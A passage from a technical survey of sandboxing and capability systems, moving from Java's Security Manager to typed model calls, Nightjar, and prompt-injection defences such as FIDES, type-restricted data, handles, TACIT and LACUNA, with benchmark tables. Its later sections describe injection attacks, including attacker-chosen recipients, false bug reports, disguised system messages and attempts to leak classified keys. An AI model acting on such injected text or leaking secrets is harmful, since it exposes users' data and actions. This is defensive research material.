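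When code tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the running code that had led to the request. This stopped simple confused deputy attacks. If an untrusted plugin called a trusted Java compiler to write to the billing file, the plugin's lack of permission would block the write. But the same rule would stop the compiler from updating its own statistics whenever the plugin called it. The compiler would have to make the Security Manager check only the compiler's permissions for that write, much as Tymshare's programs had to choose between their two authorities.

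Java's own library constantly had to raise its own permissions. For example, when a program asks for the local time, the library reads a time-zone file, even if the program itself may not read files. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, count over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own. The library's maintainers had to review every change to these methods, and design every new feature, with the Security Manager in mind. The Tcl project's guide had warned against scattering checks like this through the code of individual commands, because scattered checks are error-prone and hard to analyse. It advises developers to keep a policy together in a set of aliases.

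The maintainers saw little benefit from all this work. Java left the Security Manager off by default, and in Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of the few applications that turned it on granted their code every permission. They offer no survey to support this, but they note that Java 17 began warning users that the Security Manager would be removed, and hardly anyone discussed the warnings. Nobody has been able to enable it since JDK 24.

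JEP 411 gives several reasons for the Security Manager's low use. A developer who wanted only to restrict which files a program could read had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed, because the system could not express "everything except reading files". An application often needed the permissions of the libraries it called as well as its own. The checks were slow. Some permissions allowed operations that were safe individually but unsafe together, the same problem that led Safe-Tcl to allow only one policy per script. The Security Manager also could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list. Mullan and Buckley add that most current threats involve malicious data, which it was poorly equipped to stop.

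Some Java developers disagreed. One wrote on Foojay, a site for Java programmers, that free tools could generate policy files and that existing tools addressed every criticism except the effort of maintenance. In *New candidate JEP*, a message to Java's developers, Loïc (2024) argued that programs with plugins, such as the search engine Elasticsearch, still used the Security Manager and would become less secure without a replacement.

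The objection about plugins is the stronger of the two. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers and operating system restrictions, which they say are widely used and fairly easy to learn. But these confine a whole Java process, and a plugin normally runs in its host's process. Mullan and Buckley offer no replacement for restricting one part of a Java program more than another, so a host that needs this must now run the plugin elsewhere, for example in a separate process.

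WASI avoids the scattered checks because a component can reach the outside world only through its imports, but the host must still decide what to grant. An image converter may need only a single directory. If a program's tasks vary from one request to the next, the host has to either decide again for each request or grant enough for every task in advance, which is close to the blanket permission that most users of the Security Manager chose.

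## Calling a language model as if it were a foreign function

A C function leaves its result as bits in a register, and the binding's declaration determines how the host interprets them. A language model returns text, so calling it like a function requires a binding that turns typed arguments into a prompt and the reply into a typed value. The host can then treat that value like a sandboxed library's result, as tainted data that it must check before use.

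### A typed call, step by step

Cheng and colleagues give a complete example of such a binding to illustrate the conventional method that Nightjar is meant to replace. The program keeps a citation graph that stores, for each numbered paper, the set of papers that cite it. A user types requests in English, for example that paper 5 should cite paper 14, and a model carries them out.

The programmer describes the expected reply with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types:

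```
class OutputSchema(BaseModel):
    response: Optional[str]
    break_flag: bool
    graph: Optional[GraphSchema]
```

`Optional` means that a field may be empty. `GraphSchema`, which the programmer defines separately, describes a graph as a list of numbers and a list of edges. A call then works as follows:

1. The program converts the graph to text and puts it in a prompt with the user's request and an explanation of the three fields.
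2. It sends the prompt and the schema to the model.
3. The model writes a reply. The binding checks it against the schema and builds an `OutputSchema` object.
4. If `break_flag` is true, the program leaves its main loop and ends.
5. If `graph` is not empty, the program converts it to its own graph type and replaces the old graph.

Much of the code is glue code, as it is when calling a C library. The model has no direct access to the program's data and can only propose a new graph, which the program could inspect before accepting. But to add one edge, the model has to write out the whole graph, and it can make a mistake anywhere in the copy. A graph that has lost an edge is still valid, so checking it against the schema doesn't catch the error. With a graph of 25 papers and six requests, this program passed only a third of its tests.

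Other systems hide more of the glue code. In DSPy, a Python framework, the programmer writes a signature that names the inputs and outputs, and the framework composes the prompt and parses the reply. In Vieira, a logic programming system by Li and colleagues, the programmer declares a relation with typed arguments and attaches an English sentence with a blank for each argument. One example links a mountain's name to its height in metres. The program supplies the name, and GPT supplies the height, which must be a 32-bit integer. Vieira stores each answer, so it does not call GPT again for the same mountain. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar framework that lets Swift apps call a model with about 3 billion parameters on the user's device.

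In *Imprompt* (2026), a language for writing prompts, a custom type combines an English description with a formal constraint on the text. A program can check the constraint, but only a model or a person can judge whether a value fits the description. The other systems have the same division, though their types do not show it. For example, any 32-bit integer satisfies Vieira's declaration, even if it is the wrong height.

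### Forcing the shape of a reply

The simplest way to get a well-formed reply is for the host to check the text against the schema and, if it does not match, send the model the error message and ask for another version. Each retry adds another call, and the host needs a fallback in case every attempt fails.

Constrained decoding instead prevents the model from writing text that breaks the schema. A model produces text in short pieces called tokens. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A constrained decoder works out which tokens could come next in a valid reply and rules out the rest. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the decoder uses

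*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summing over all *u* in *A*

for the allowed tokens, and zero for all others.

Suppose the schema requires a Boolean. The model assigns a probability of 60% to "The", 25% to "true", 5% to "false" and 10% to everything else. The decoder keeps only "true" and "false" and rescales them to 83% and 17%. The program gets a Boolean, but without the constraint the model might have written "The document does not mention this". The programmer can avoid forcing a guess by adding a third option, such as "unknown".

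A binding for a C library can check a value only after the library returns it, whereas constrained decoding constrains the value as the model generates it. But the decoder usually runs on the model provider's servers, so the host depends on the provider's software unless it checks the reply again. A length limit can also cut off a reply before it is complete.

Tool calls use schemas too, because the host has to parse the arguments. In *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, Meijer gave a model a calculator whose only argument was a string containing an arithmetic expression. When he asked for the sum of the numbers from 10 down to 0, the model sometimes sent `10+9+8+...+1+0`. This satisfies the schema because it is a string, but the calculator cannot evaluate the dots.

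### Values, effects and handlers

In a simple typed call, the model can only return a value. Cheng and colleagues' natural function interface also covers models that need the host to do something before they can finish. A specification of such an interface has three parts:

- The values are the types of data that can cross the boundary. A function α converts a host value to a form the model can read, and γ converts it back.
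- The effects are the requests that the model can make. When the model issues one, it stops and waits.
- The handlers are the host's code for fulfilling these requests. A handler can resume the model with a result or cancel it.

Ordinary tool use has a single effect, `Call`, which names a function *f* and an argument *v*. The host decides in advance which functions the model may name. The handler is

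Call(*f*, *v*) → resume α(*f*(γ(*v*)))

It converts the argument to a host value, runs the function, converts the result and lets the model continue. An RLBox trampoline does much the same for a callback from a C library.

Cheng and colleagues say that standard tool-calling interfaces lack an explicit way for a handler to cancel the model. With one, a handler can abandon the model's work and continue the host program elsewhere, such as after a loop.

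### Sharing variables with Nightjar

Nightjar uses such an interface to give prompts direct access to a Python program's variables. In Nightjar, the citation program needs no schema and no conversion functions. The programmer writes a prompt in the middle of the code, here in shortened form:

```
"""prompt
Carry out <query> on <graph> and save a <:response>.
If the user wants to stop, break.
"""
```

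Angle brackets mark variables the model may read, and a colon marks those it may assign. In the formal specification, these are the sets *X*ᵢ and *X*ₒ. Here *X*ᵢ contains `query` and `graph`, and *X*ₒ contains `response`. A third set, *L*, lists the places in the program the model may jump to. It includes `break` because the prompt is inside a loop.

Suppose the user types "Exit, please." The model issues the effect `Lookup(query)`. The handler confirms that `query` is in *X*ᵢ and resumes the model with the user's text. The model then issues `Goto(break)`, and the handler leaves the loop without resuming the model. If the model had issued a `Lookup` for a variable outside *X*ᵢ, such as one holding a password, the handler would have returned an error message. The handler also prevents the model from finishing until `response` has a value.

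Including `graph` in *X*ᵢ lets the model change the graph as well as read it, even though `graph` is not in *X*ₒ. `Lookup(graph)` returns a reference to the graph, and another effect, `Set`, changes whatever a reference points to. The example needs this because the model has to add paper 5 to the set of papers that cite paper 14. A programmer who wants the model to read an object without changing it has to pass a copy or a read-only wrapper.

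Cheng and colleagues found this general version slow and unable to handle some Python features, so they built a faster one. It replaces the effects for reading and writing data with `Eval` and `Exec`, which run Python code the model writes. To add the citation, the model ran `graph.edges[14].add(5)`. Nightjar's instructions also tell the model it can use Python's built-in functions, including `open`, which opens files, and `globals`, which returns all of a module's global variables. Checking the names in `Lookup` requests does not limit what such code can reach.

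Cheng and colleagues wrote 25 test programs to measure the effect of sharing variables, and ran each one five times with two models from 2025. They compared Nightjar with typed calls alone, and with typed calls where the model could also run Python in a separate environment. The table gives the average share of tests passed and the average time.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
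| Typed calls | 78%, 8.0 s | 74%, 4.5 s |
| Typed calls with separate Python | 66%, 36.8 s | 72%, 50.3 s |
| Nightjar, general version | 60%, 55.6 s | 61%, 39.0 s |
| Nightjar, Python version | 85%, 25.9 s | 78%, 19.6 s |

The researchers report that Nightjar raised accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points and took 0.4 to 4.3 times as long to run, with 39.6% fewer lines of code on average. The accuracy and runtime ranges each combine two comparisons. The 19-point gain and the factor of 0.4 come from the comparison with separate Python. Compared with plain typed calls, Nightjar gained 7 points with one model and 4 with the other, and took more than three times as long with both. The 4-point gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The researchers designed the tests themselves, partly to include tasks that change a program's variables in complicated ways.

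Nightjar had an advantage over plain typed calls only when the model could run Python inside the host program. The version with a narrower interface passed fewer tests than typed calls did. Safe bindings have developed in the opposite direction. Firefox's developers found many of their bugs in structures that Firefox shared with libjpeg, and RLBox was written to control that sharing. With a typed call, the host can check everything the model produced in one place, when the reply arrives, but after a Nightjar prompt it would have to check every one of its own objects that the model could have reached.

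### Well-formed values that an attacker chose

When a model reads text from strangers, a type check gives more protection for some types than for others. Suppose a program asks a model whether an email is urgent and requires a Boolean answer. The email's author may be able to control the answer through prompt injection, but can only choose between true and false. The programmer can check that the program does nothing dangerous in either case.

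Now suppose the program calls the model to find Bob's address in the email. A validator can check that the reply has the form of an email address, but both `bob@example.com` and `bob@attacker.example` pass. The check protects the mail software from malformed input but does not protect the user from sending a document to the wrong person. To prevent that, the host would have to compare the address with something the attacker cannot write to, such as the user's address book.

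The host can also avoid taking the address from the email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that tracks where each piece of data came from. For a function that sends a message, a host using FIDES can require the recipient to come from a trusted source, such as the user's request, but allow the text to come from a web search.

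### Limiting which types may cross

One way to protect an agent from prompt injection is to use two models, a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023 and called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. In the strict form of the pattern, nothing the quarantined model writes reaches the privileged one. This rules out many useful agents. A bug-fixing agent, for instance, has to learn something from bug reports, which are untrusted because anyone can file them.

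In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let data reach the privileged model only if it is an integer, a floating-point number, a Boolean or a choice from a fixed list. The developer writes the list, so none of the attacker's own words can get through. They tested three agents with and without this restriction.

| Agent | What crosses | Tasks completed, without and with the restriction | Successful attacks, without and with the restriction |
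|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | Proposed time slots | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Type of bug and places in the code | 49.7%, 14.6% | 94.3%, 0% |

In the shopping agent, the quarantined model rates how strongly each review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged model sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews. One review with hidden instructions therefore has little effect, as long as most reviews are genuine. The scheduling agent loses no functionality, because a meeting time can be chosen from a fixed list.

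A bug report is much harder to reduce to numbers. Jacob and colleagues retitled and expanded their paper in May 2026, and the new version describes a more elaborate bug-fixing agent. A quarantined agent reads the report and picks one of 52 bug types and one of three difficulty levels. It also lists suspicious regions of code by file number, first and last line, and role. A planner that has not seen the report uses this information to write three plans in English. A quarantined judge that has seen the report then compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. Finally, the privileged agent attempts the fix using the list of regions and the chosen plan.

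With this design, the agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs (45.0%), while an undefended agent fixed 123 (68.3%). The restricted agent therefore still fixed about a third fewer bugs.

No attacks succeeded, mostly because of the design, and Jacob and colleagues ran them only to confirm that it worked. They acknowledge that the restriction does not stop deception. If a trading program scores social media posts about companies, an attacker can flood it with negative posts, and every score will still be a valid number. Similarly, a false bug report could direct the bug-fixing agent to a program's login code and label the problem "improper permissions".

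### How much a choice can carry

A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. A text of *n* characters from an alphabet of *a* characters can take *aⁿ* forms, so it carries at most *n* log₂ *a* bits. The table gives these limits for some of the values discussed here, assuming 63 possible characters for a method name (letters, digits and the underscore) and 95 for ordinary text.

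| What crosses | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A Boolean | 2 | 1 |
| The best of three plans | 3 | 1.6 |
| A type of bug | 52 | 5.7 |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| A method name of 30 characters | about 10⁵⁴ | 179 |
| A text of 100 characters | about 10¹⁹⁸ | 657 |

A developer can test how an agent responds to each of 52 types of bug, but not to each of 10¹⁹⁸ texts. FIDES uses this difference by recording a type with each value and ranking types by how much information they can carry, with Booleans lowest, then fixed lists, then strings. A policy can then reject a string from an untrusted source but let an agent act on a Boolean, because a Boolean gives the source only one bit of influence.

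A program can receive more bits by querying the model repeatedly or accepting a list. In a project with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, the file number of a suspicious region carries 12 bits, its first and last lines up to 10 bits each, and its role, one of eight, another 3. At 35 bits per region, 19 regions can carry more information than 100 characters of text. The privileged model still receives only file names and line numbers, which do not form instructions. The safety of Jacob and colleagues' design therefore depends more on the form of the data than on its quantity. The same is true of their integers, which have no upper limit in principle and could encode any text. They argue that a number cannot express a command. A developer who doubts this can restrict every integer to a range.

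Counting bits also doesn't measure harm. If a Boolean decides whether the program pays an invoice, one bit is enough to steal the money.

Short strings are a harder case than numbers. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider a programming agent that needs to use untrusted documentation. They suggest that a quarantined model convert it into a strictly formatted list of functions, with method names limited to, for example, 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a blog post about their paper, doubts that this limit is safe. He imagines a method with the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which alludes to a Unix command for deleting whole directories.

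Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) nevertheless let short pieces of free text through in *Twin Agent*. Their quarantined agent follows the privileged agent's work and sends it hints of at most 100 or 200 characters. They reason that attacks on the latest models usually need long texts, while a useful hint can be short. Their bug-fixing agent solved about as many problems as an undefended one. But a small share of the attacks they designed specifically for it succeeded, and they offer no formal guarantee.

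### Names instead of values

The privileged model often needs to pass text along but not read it. The host can then keep the text and give the model an opaque handle, a name that stands for it. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a quarantined model finds an email address in an untrusted text, and the host stores the address in a variable. The privileged model can use the variable's name in a tool call but cannot see the address. Omniglot uses the same technique when it gives a C library a number in place of a host object.

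Costa and colleagues show how this works in FIDES. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague as a Slack message:

1. The model calls `read_emails(number=3)`.
2. The host stores the emails and returns only the name `#read_emails_0`.
3. The model calls `send_message`, with the colleague as the recipient and `#read_emails_0` as the message.
4. The host replaces the name with the emails and sends the message.

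The emails never enter the model's context, so instructions hidden in them cannot affect which tools it calls. If the user wants a summary instead, the model passes the name to a quarantined model, and the host stores the summary under a new name. Constrained decoding can ensure that the model writes only names that exist. FIDES lets the model read a tool's result directly if the result is no less trusted and no more confidential than what the model has already seen.

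Meijer uses names for a different reason, which is to prevent the model from changing a tool's result. He found that models sometimes ignore a result when it conflicts with their own answer. When a calculator returned 0 for 1 + 2, the model still answered 3. In his design, the host stores the result under a name such as `@Sum`, and the model writes `@Sum` in its answer. The host then replaces the name with the number before the user sees it.

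Handles do not work when the next step depends on the hidden value. If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, the agent has to find out what the tasks are. FIDES can have a quarantined model extract a value of a restricted type, or it can show the text to the main model, which may then lose permission to use some tools. The extra complexity modestly reduces performance. With its security policies switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a simple agent on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes prompt injection attacks.

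A hidden value still reaches the tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection in calendar data can change the content of an email even when it cannot change the recipient. If the hidden value is the recipient's address, as in their stored-address example, an attacker who controls the text can choose where the email goes, even though the privileged model never reads that text. Costa and colleagues found that every agent design they tested, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks when they switched off the policies. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo.

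## Having the host compiler check code that a model writes

When a model requests one tool at a time, the host can decide on each request separately. Many agents now write short programs instead, which call several tools, loop over the results and choose what to do next. This takes fewer exchanges with the model, but the host can no longer predict what the program will do by checking individual values. Two systems from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, have the model write Scala and run the code only if the compiler accepts it.

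Martin Odersky and colleagues describe the first system, TACIT, in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. An agent connects to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to offer tools to models, and sends a snippet of Scala in a tool call. TACIT compiles the snippet with additional checks, runs it if it passes, and returns the output or the compiler's error messages. The snippet can use files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

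TACIT's checks have to work even if the code's author is trying to defeat them, because the untrusted component writes the code. RLBox's checks guard only against accidental mistakes by the host's own programmers.

### Capture sets and pure functions

Capabilities in Scala are ordinary objects, as in other object-capability systems. Scala's capture checker, an experimental part of the compiler, records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. This record is the capture set. Suppose `f` is a capability for a file, and a function writes a string to it:

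```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
```

The function has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. It takes a string, returns no useful result (`Unit`) and may use `f`. The compiler works out the capture set from the function's body, so the author cannot hide the use of `f` by leaving it out of the type. Scala writes function types in three ways:

| Type | Capabilities the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | None |
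| `String ->{f} Unit` | Only `f` |
| `String => Unit` | Any |

A function with an empty capture set is pure. It can compute a result from its argument, but it cannot write to a file, print or send anything over the network. The compiler accepts a pure function where any function is allowed, but not the reverse.

Wrapping a capability in another object does not hide it. A logger that writes to the file `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, so a function that uses the logger is not pure either.

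Older capability languages could not allow a global object for the console or the file system, because any code could have used it. Scala's capture checking makes such objects possible by including the capability in the capture set of any function that prints through the global `Console` object. Programmers can therefore adopt capture checking without explicitly passing every capability through the whole program.

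The extra check is fairly quick. In *What's in the Box*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025) found that it took less than 15% of the total compile time for Scala's standard library.

### Secrets that the model can process but not see

TACIT uses pure functions mainly to protect secrets. Suppose a coding agent relies on a cloud model and works on a project that contains passwords for online services. The agent may need to use these passwords, but the model's provider should not receive them.

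The person who sets up TACIT marks certain files as classified. Reading one of them produces a `Classified[String]`, a container that holds the text, instead of an ordinary string. The main way to work with the content is the container's `map` method:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies the function `op` to the hidden content and puts the result in a new container. The arrow `->` means that `op` must be pure. For example, the compiler accepts this code:

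```
val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
val upper = key.map(s => s.trim.toUpperCase)
```

Removing spaces and capitalising letters requires no capability, and `upper` is still classified. The compiler rejects the following code, which closely resembles a snippet that an agent wrote during the researchers' tests:

```
key.map { s => println(s"GitHub API Key: $s") }
```

Printing requires a capability because the model receives the printed text. The function therefore has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`, where `x$1` is the compiler's name for the printing capability. But `map` requires `String -> Unit`, so the compiler reports that this capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", and TACIT does not run the snippet. Writing the secret to a file inside `map` fails for the same reason.

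A snippet may print the container itself, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. TACIT sends the real content to the user's terminal through a separate channel that the model cannot read.

Some tasks need a model to read the secret text. For these, TACIT provides a function called `chat`, which passes the text to a second model that the user trusts, such as one running locally. The answer comes back in a container:

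```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val doc = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarize:", doc)
}
println(summary)
```

The user sees the summary of the contract, while the cloud model receives asterisks in its place. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the model can submit `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result, which only the user can read. This follows Willison's Dual LLM pattern, with the compiler preventing the planning model from reading the text.

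`Classified` protects the host's data from untrusted code, whereas RLBox's tainted type protects the host from untrusted data. Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox alone does not prevent untrusted code from leaking the host's data. If the sandbox allows an agent to read a file and contact its model's provider, the agent can send the file's content to the provider without breaking the sandbox's rules.

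### File access that ends with a block

The `requestFileSystem` function in the last example gives a snippet access to a directory for the duration of a block of code. In slightly simplified form, its declaration is:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(op: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The function creates a capability for the directory `root`, passes it to the block `op` and returns the block's result. The code in the block can read a file and return its text, but it cannot keep the capability for later. The compiler rejects this attempt:

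```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

The block returns a function that would read the file after the block ends. The function has `fs` in its capture set, but `fs` does not exist outside the block, so the result type `T` cannot refer to it. In one test, the compiler rejected a snippet that returned a list of file objects from the block, because each object contained the file system capability.

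A snippet also cannot open a new block inside `map` to save a secret, because `requestFileSystem` itself needs a capability that pure functions lack.

The compiler can't check file paths because a program may build them as it runs, so the library checks at run time that each path is inside `root`. Similar functions give access to other programs and the network, and check each command or host name against a list.

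The snippet itself supplies the directory and these lists, so a hostile model could write one that requests wider access. A later version of the project's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *TACIT*, describes limits that the operator can set on these requests. File access is limited to the server's working directory by default. Network access has no default limit, so unless the operator sets one, it is restricted only by the snippet's own list of hosts.

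### Safe mode and the trusted base

Some features of Scala would let a snippet bypass capture checking. For example, a cast can make the compiler treat a function that writes to a file as a pure function. TACIT therefore requires model-written code to use a restricted form of the language. Scala's *Safe Mode*, a page of the language's reference manual, lists six restrictions:

- The code may not use unchecked casts or pattern matches.
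- It may not use the `caps.unsafe` module, which contains ways around capture checking.
- It may not use `@unchecked` annotations, which turn off some of the compiler's checks.
- It may not use reflection, which finds classes and methods by name while the program runs.
- The compiler must check captures, including changes to variables.
- The code may use a global object only if that object is itself implemented safely.

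Library authors who need features that safe mode forbids can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which lets safe code call it even though the compiler has not checked it under safe mode's rules. In the manual's example, a module called `CheckedMailer` shows the user each email and passes it to an ordinary `Mailer` only if the user agrees. An agent can call `CheckedMailer` but not the underlying `Mailer`. As with a safe wrapper in Rust, whoever writes `CheckedMailer` is responsible for making it safe for every caller. Odersky and colleagues suggest that a proof in the style of RustBelt could cover this boundary between safe code and `@assumeSafe` modules. So far, machine-checked proofs cover the basic type system for capture checking, but not safe mode.

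Safe mode is still experimental. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* announced it as intended for agent-written and other untrusted code. Before TACIT adopted safe mode, the server searched snippets for forbidden text patterns, according to an earlier version of the documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*. This check is weaker because programmers can often write the same operation in several ways.

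The capture checker also does not yet cover the whole standard library. In *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) explain that Scala's types could not express some necessary rules. For example, a `Future` runs code on another thread, so that code must not capture resources that belong to the current thread. They extend the checker so that a type can allow or exclude a whole category of capabilities.

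A function inside `map` could also leak the secret by throwing an exception that contains it. Tracking exceptions in the types would be impractical because almost any operation can fail, so the library instead catches them at run time and hides their content. As a result, if a function inside `map` fails, the agent may see no sign of an error while the user gets an empty answer.

TACIT's trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, the library, the runtime and the local model, if there is one. The library and its supporting code come to about 1,000 lines. The compiler is far larger than the 300-line core of LFI's verifier, and a bug in the compiler's capture checker could let a harmful snippet run. The developers advise users to turn off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web, because the agent's model can use them to bypass TACIT entirely.

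### Testing whether secrets leak

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of secrets, including passwords and internal documents. They ran each of two cloud models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, through 131 trials with the secrets in `Classified` containers and 131 with the secrets as ordinary strings.

In 120 of the trials, the user asked for something legitimate, such as a list of the functions described in a manual or a summary of a secret report. The researchers combined 12 such tasks with 10 prompt injections. Some injections were disguised as system messages or claimed that the secrets were only test data, and others contained ready-made Scala code to read the secret files. In the other 11 trials, the user tried to obtain secrets, six times with a cover story such as an emergency password change. The table gives the share of trials in which no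 secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | With `Classified` | With ordinary strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 with malicious users | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 with malicious users | 100% | 27.3% |
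| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the containers, secrets leaked in 13 trials. In ten of these a malicious user had asked for them, and the other three leaks came from prompt injection, all with MiniMax. Claude resisted every injection without help from the compiler, so its 120 injection trials are weak evidence about the type system. The case for TACIT's protection therefore depends mainly on its type rules, and the experiment checks that the implementation follows them.

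The containers did not make the agents less useful. Claude completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with them and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suspect Claude's gain is partly an artefact of the setup. Without the containers, when the secrets were ordinary strings, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

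### Performance on ordinary tasks

Odersky and colleagues also compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks that contain no attacks. τ²-bench simulates conversations with customers, and SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real software problems. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over ten runs per task for τ²-bench.

| Benchmark | Model | Tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
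| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The researchers attribute the small gains on τ²-bench to typed results and helpful error messages, not to the safety rules. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the snippets needed another attempt, depending on the model and the task. Models often failed to handle a value that might be missing, or wrote a dollar sign in a way that Scala treats as the start of a variable name. They usually fixed these errors within one or two attempts.

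### LACUNA's typed gaps

In LACUNA, by Zhao and colleagues, the model call is part of the host program. The programmer writes `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in English and `T` is the type of the expected result. The call acts as a gap in the program, which a model fills with code when execution reaches it:

1. LACUNA sends the model the request, the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables available at that point.
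2. The model writes Scala code for the gap.
3. LACUNA inserts the code into the surrounding statement and compiles the result, with the same settings as the rest of the program.
4. If the compiler accepts the code, it runs with the program's current data and returns a value of type `T`.
5. If the compiler rejects the code, LACUNA sends the errors to the model and asks for another version. After a set number of failures, it throws an exception that the host program can handle.

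The model's code can use any function available at the gap, so tools are ordinary functions. The code can also call `agent` again to split the task into smaller parts, each with its own expected type.

LACUNA runs text from a model inside the host program, as the shopping assistant did with Python's `eval`. But `eval` does not check types before it runs an expression. Compiled languages normally can't run new source code while a program is running, because compilation discards much of the information about variable names and types. Zhao and colleagues added an operation to the Scala compiler that preserves this information for each gap.

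One of their examples shows why it helps to check the whole snippet first. A program has a variable for an account balance and asks a model to change it:

```
var balance: Int = 100
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")
```

Suppose the model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first line is correct, but the second produces a string where the program needs an integer. The compiler rejects both lines together, so the balance stays at 100. A Python program that checked the type only after running the code would already have reduced the balance to 50. If it then ran a corrected version, the balance would fall to 0.

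This protection covers only errors that the compiler can find. If a snippet type-checks but loses its network connection halfway through, the steps it has already completed remain in effect.

### Scope as the permission set

The scope of a gap is the set of variables and functions that code can use at that point in the program. With capture checking on, the scope also determines what the model's code may do, because every tool with outside effects requires a capability. If no network capability is in scope, the model's code cannot send anything over the network, even if the model receives an injected instruction to do so.

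Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a function called `withIO`, which makes a capability named `io` available inside a block. In the first of two requests, the program asks for the contents of a file. The model writes `readFile(io, "/etc/hosts")`, and the compiler accepts it because the result is plain text. In the second, the program asks for a function that reads files, and the model writes:

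```
(p: String) => readFile(io, p)
```

The compiler rejects this code because the function would keep `io` after the block had ended. TACIT enforces the same rule, but the model's code requests the capability, whereas in LACUNA the host's programmer decides where `io` exists. The programmer can let the model read files at one gap and use the network at another, without allowing both at once. To hide the host's local variables as well, the programmer can put the gap inside a separate function and pass in only the data it needs.

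LACUNA also lets programs process classified data more flexibly. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write the function for `map` without seeing the secret. In LACUNA, this function can contain a gap for a trusted local model, which sees the content and writes code to suit it. The compiler requires this code to be pure as well. Hidden instructions in a contract might still trick the local model into writing a false summary, but its code could not send the contract anywhere.

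### Prompt injection in AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that measures how well agents resist prompt injection. An agent works on tasks with simulated tools for banking, office work, Slack messages or travel, and some of the text the tools return contains an attacker's instructions. The benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker achieves their goal.

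The EPFL researchers ran both of their systems on AgentDojo with two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. They compared the results with published figures for CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from while an agent's program runs. The table gives the share of user tasks completed, with the number of successful attacks in brackets.

| Setting | Model | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
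| Banking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% (0) | 56.9% (0) | 63.2% (0) |
| Banking | o4-mini-high | 62.5% (1) | 59.0% (0) | 66.0% (0) |
| Office | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (0) | 50.5% (0) | 56.3% (4) |
| Office | o4-mini-high | 81.4% (0) | 52.9% (0) | 55.5% (0) |
| Slack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.6% (0) | 40.0% (0) | 42.9% (2) |
| Slack | o4-mini-high | 68.6% (0) | 47.6% (0) | 49.5% (1) |
| Travel | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% (0) | 64.3% (0) | 63.6% (1) |
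| Travel | o4-mini-high | 74.3% (0) | 68.6% (1) | 71.4% (0) |

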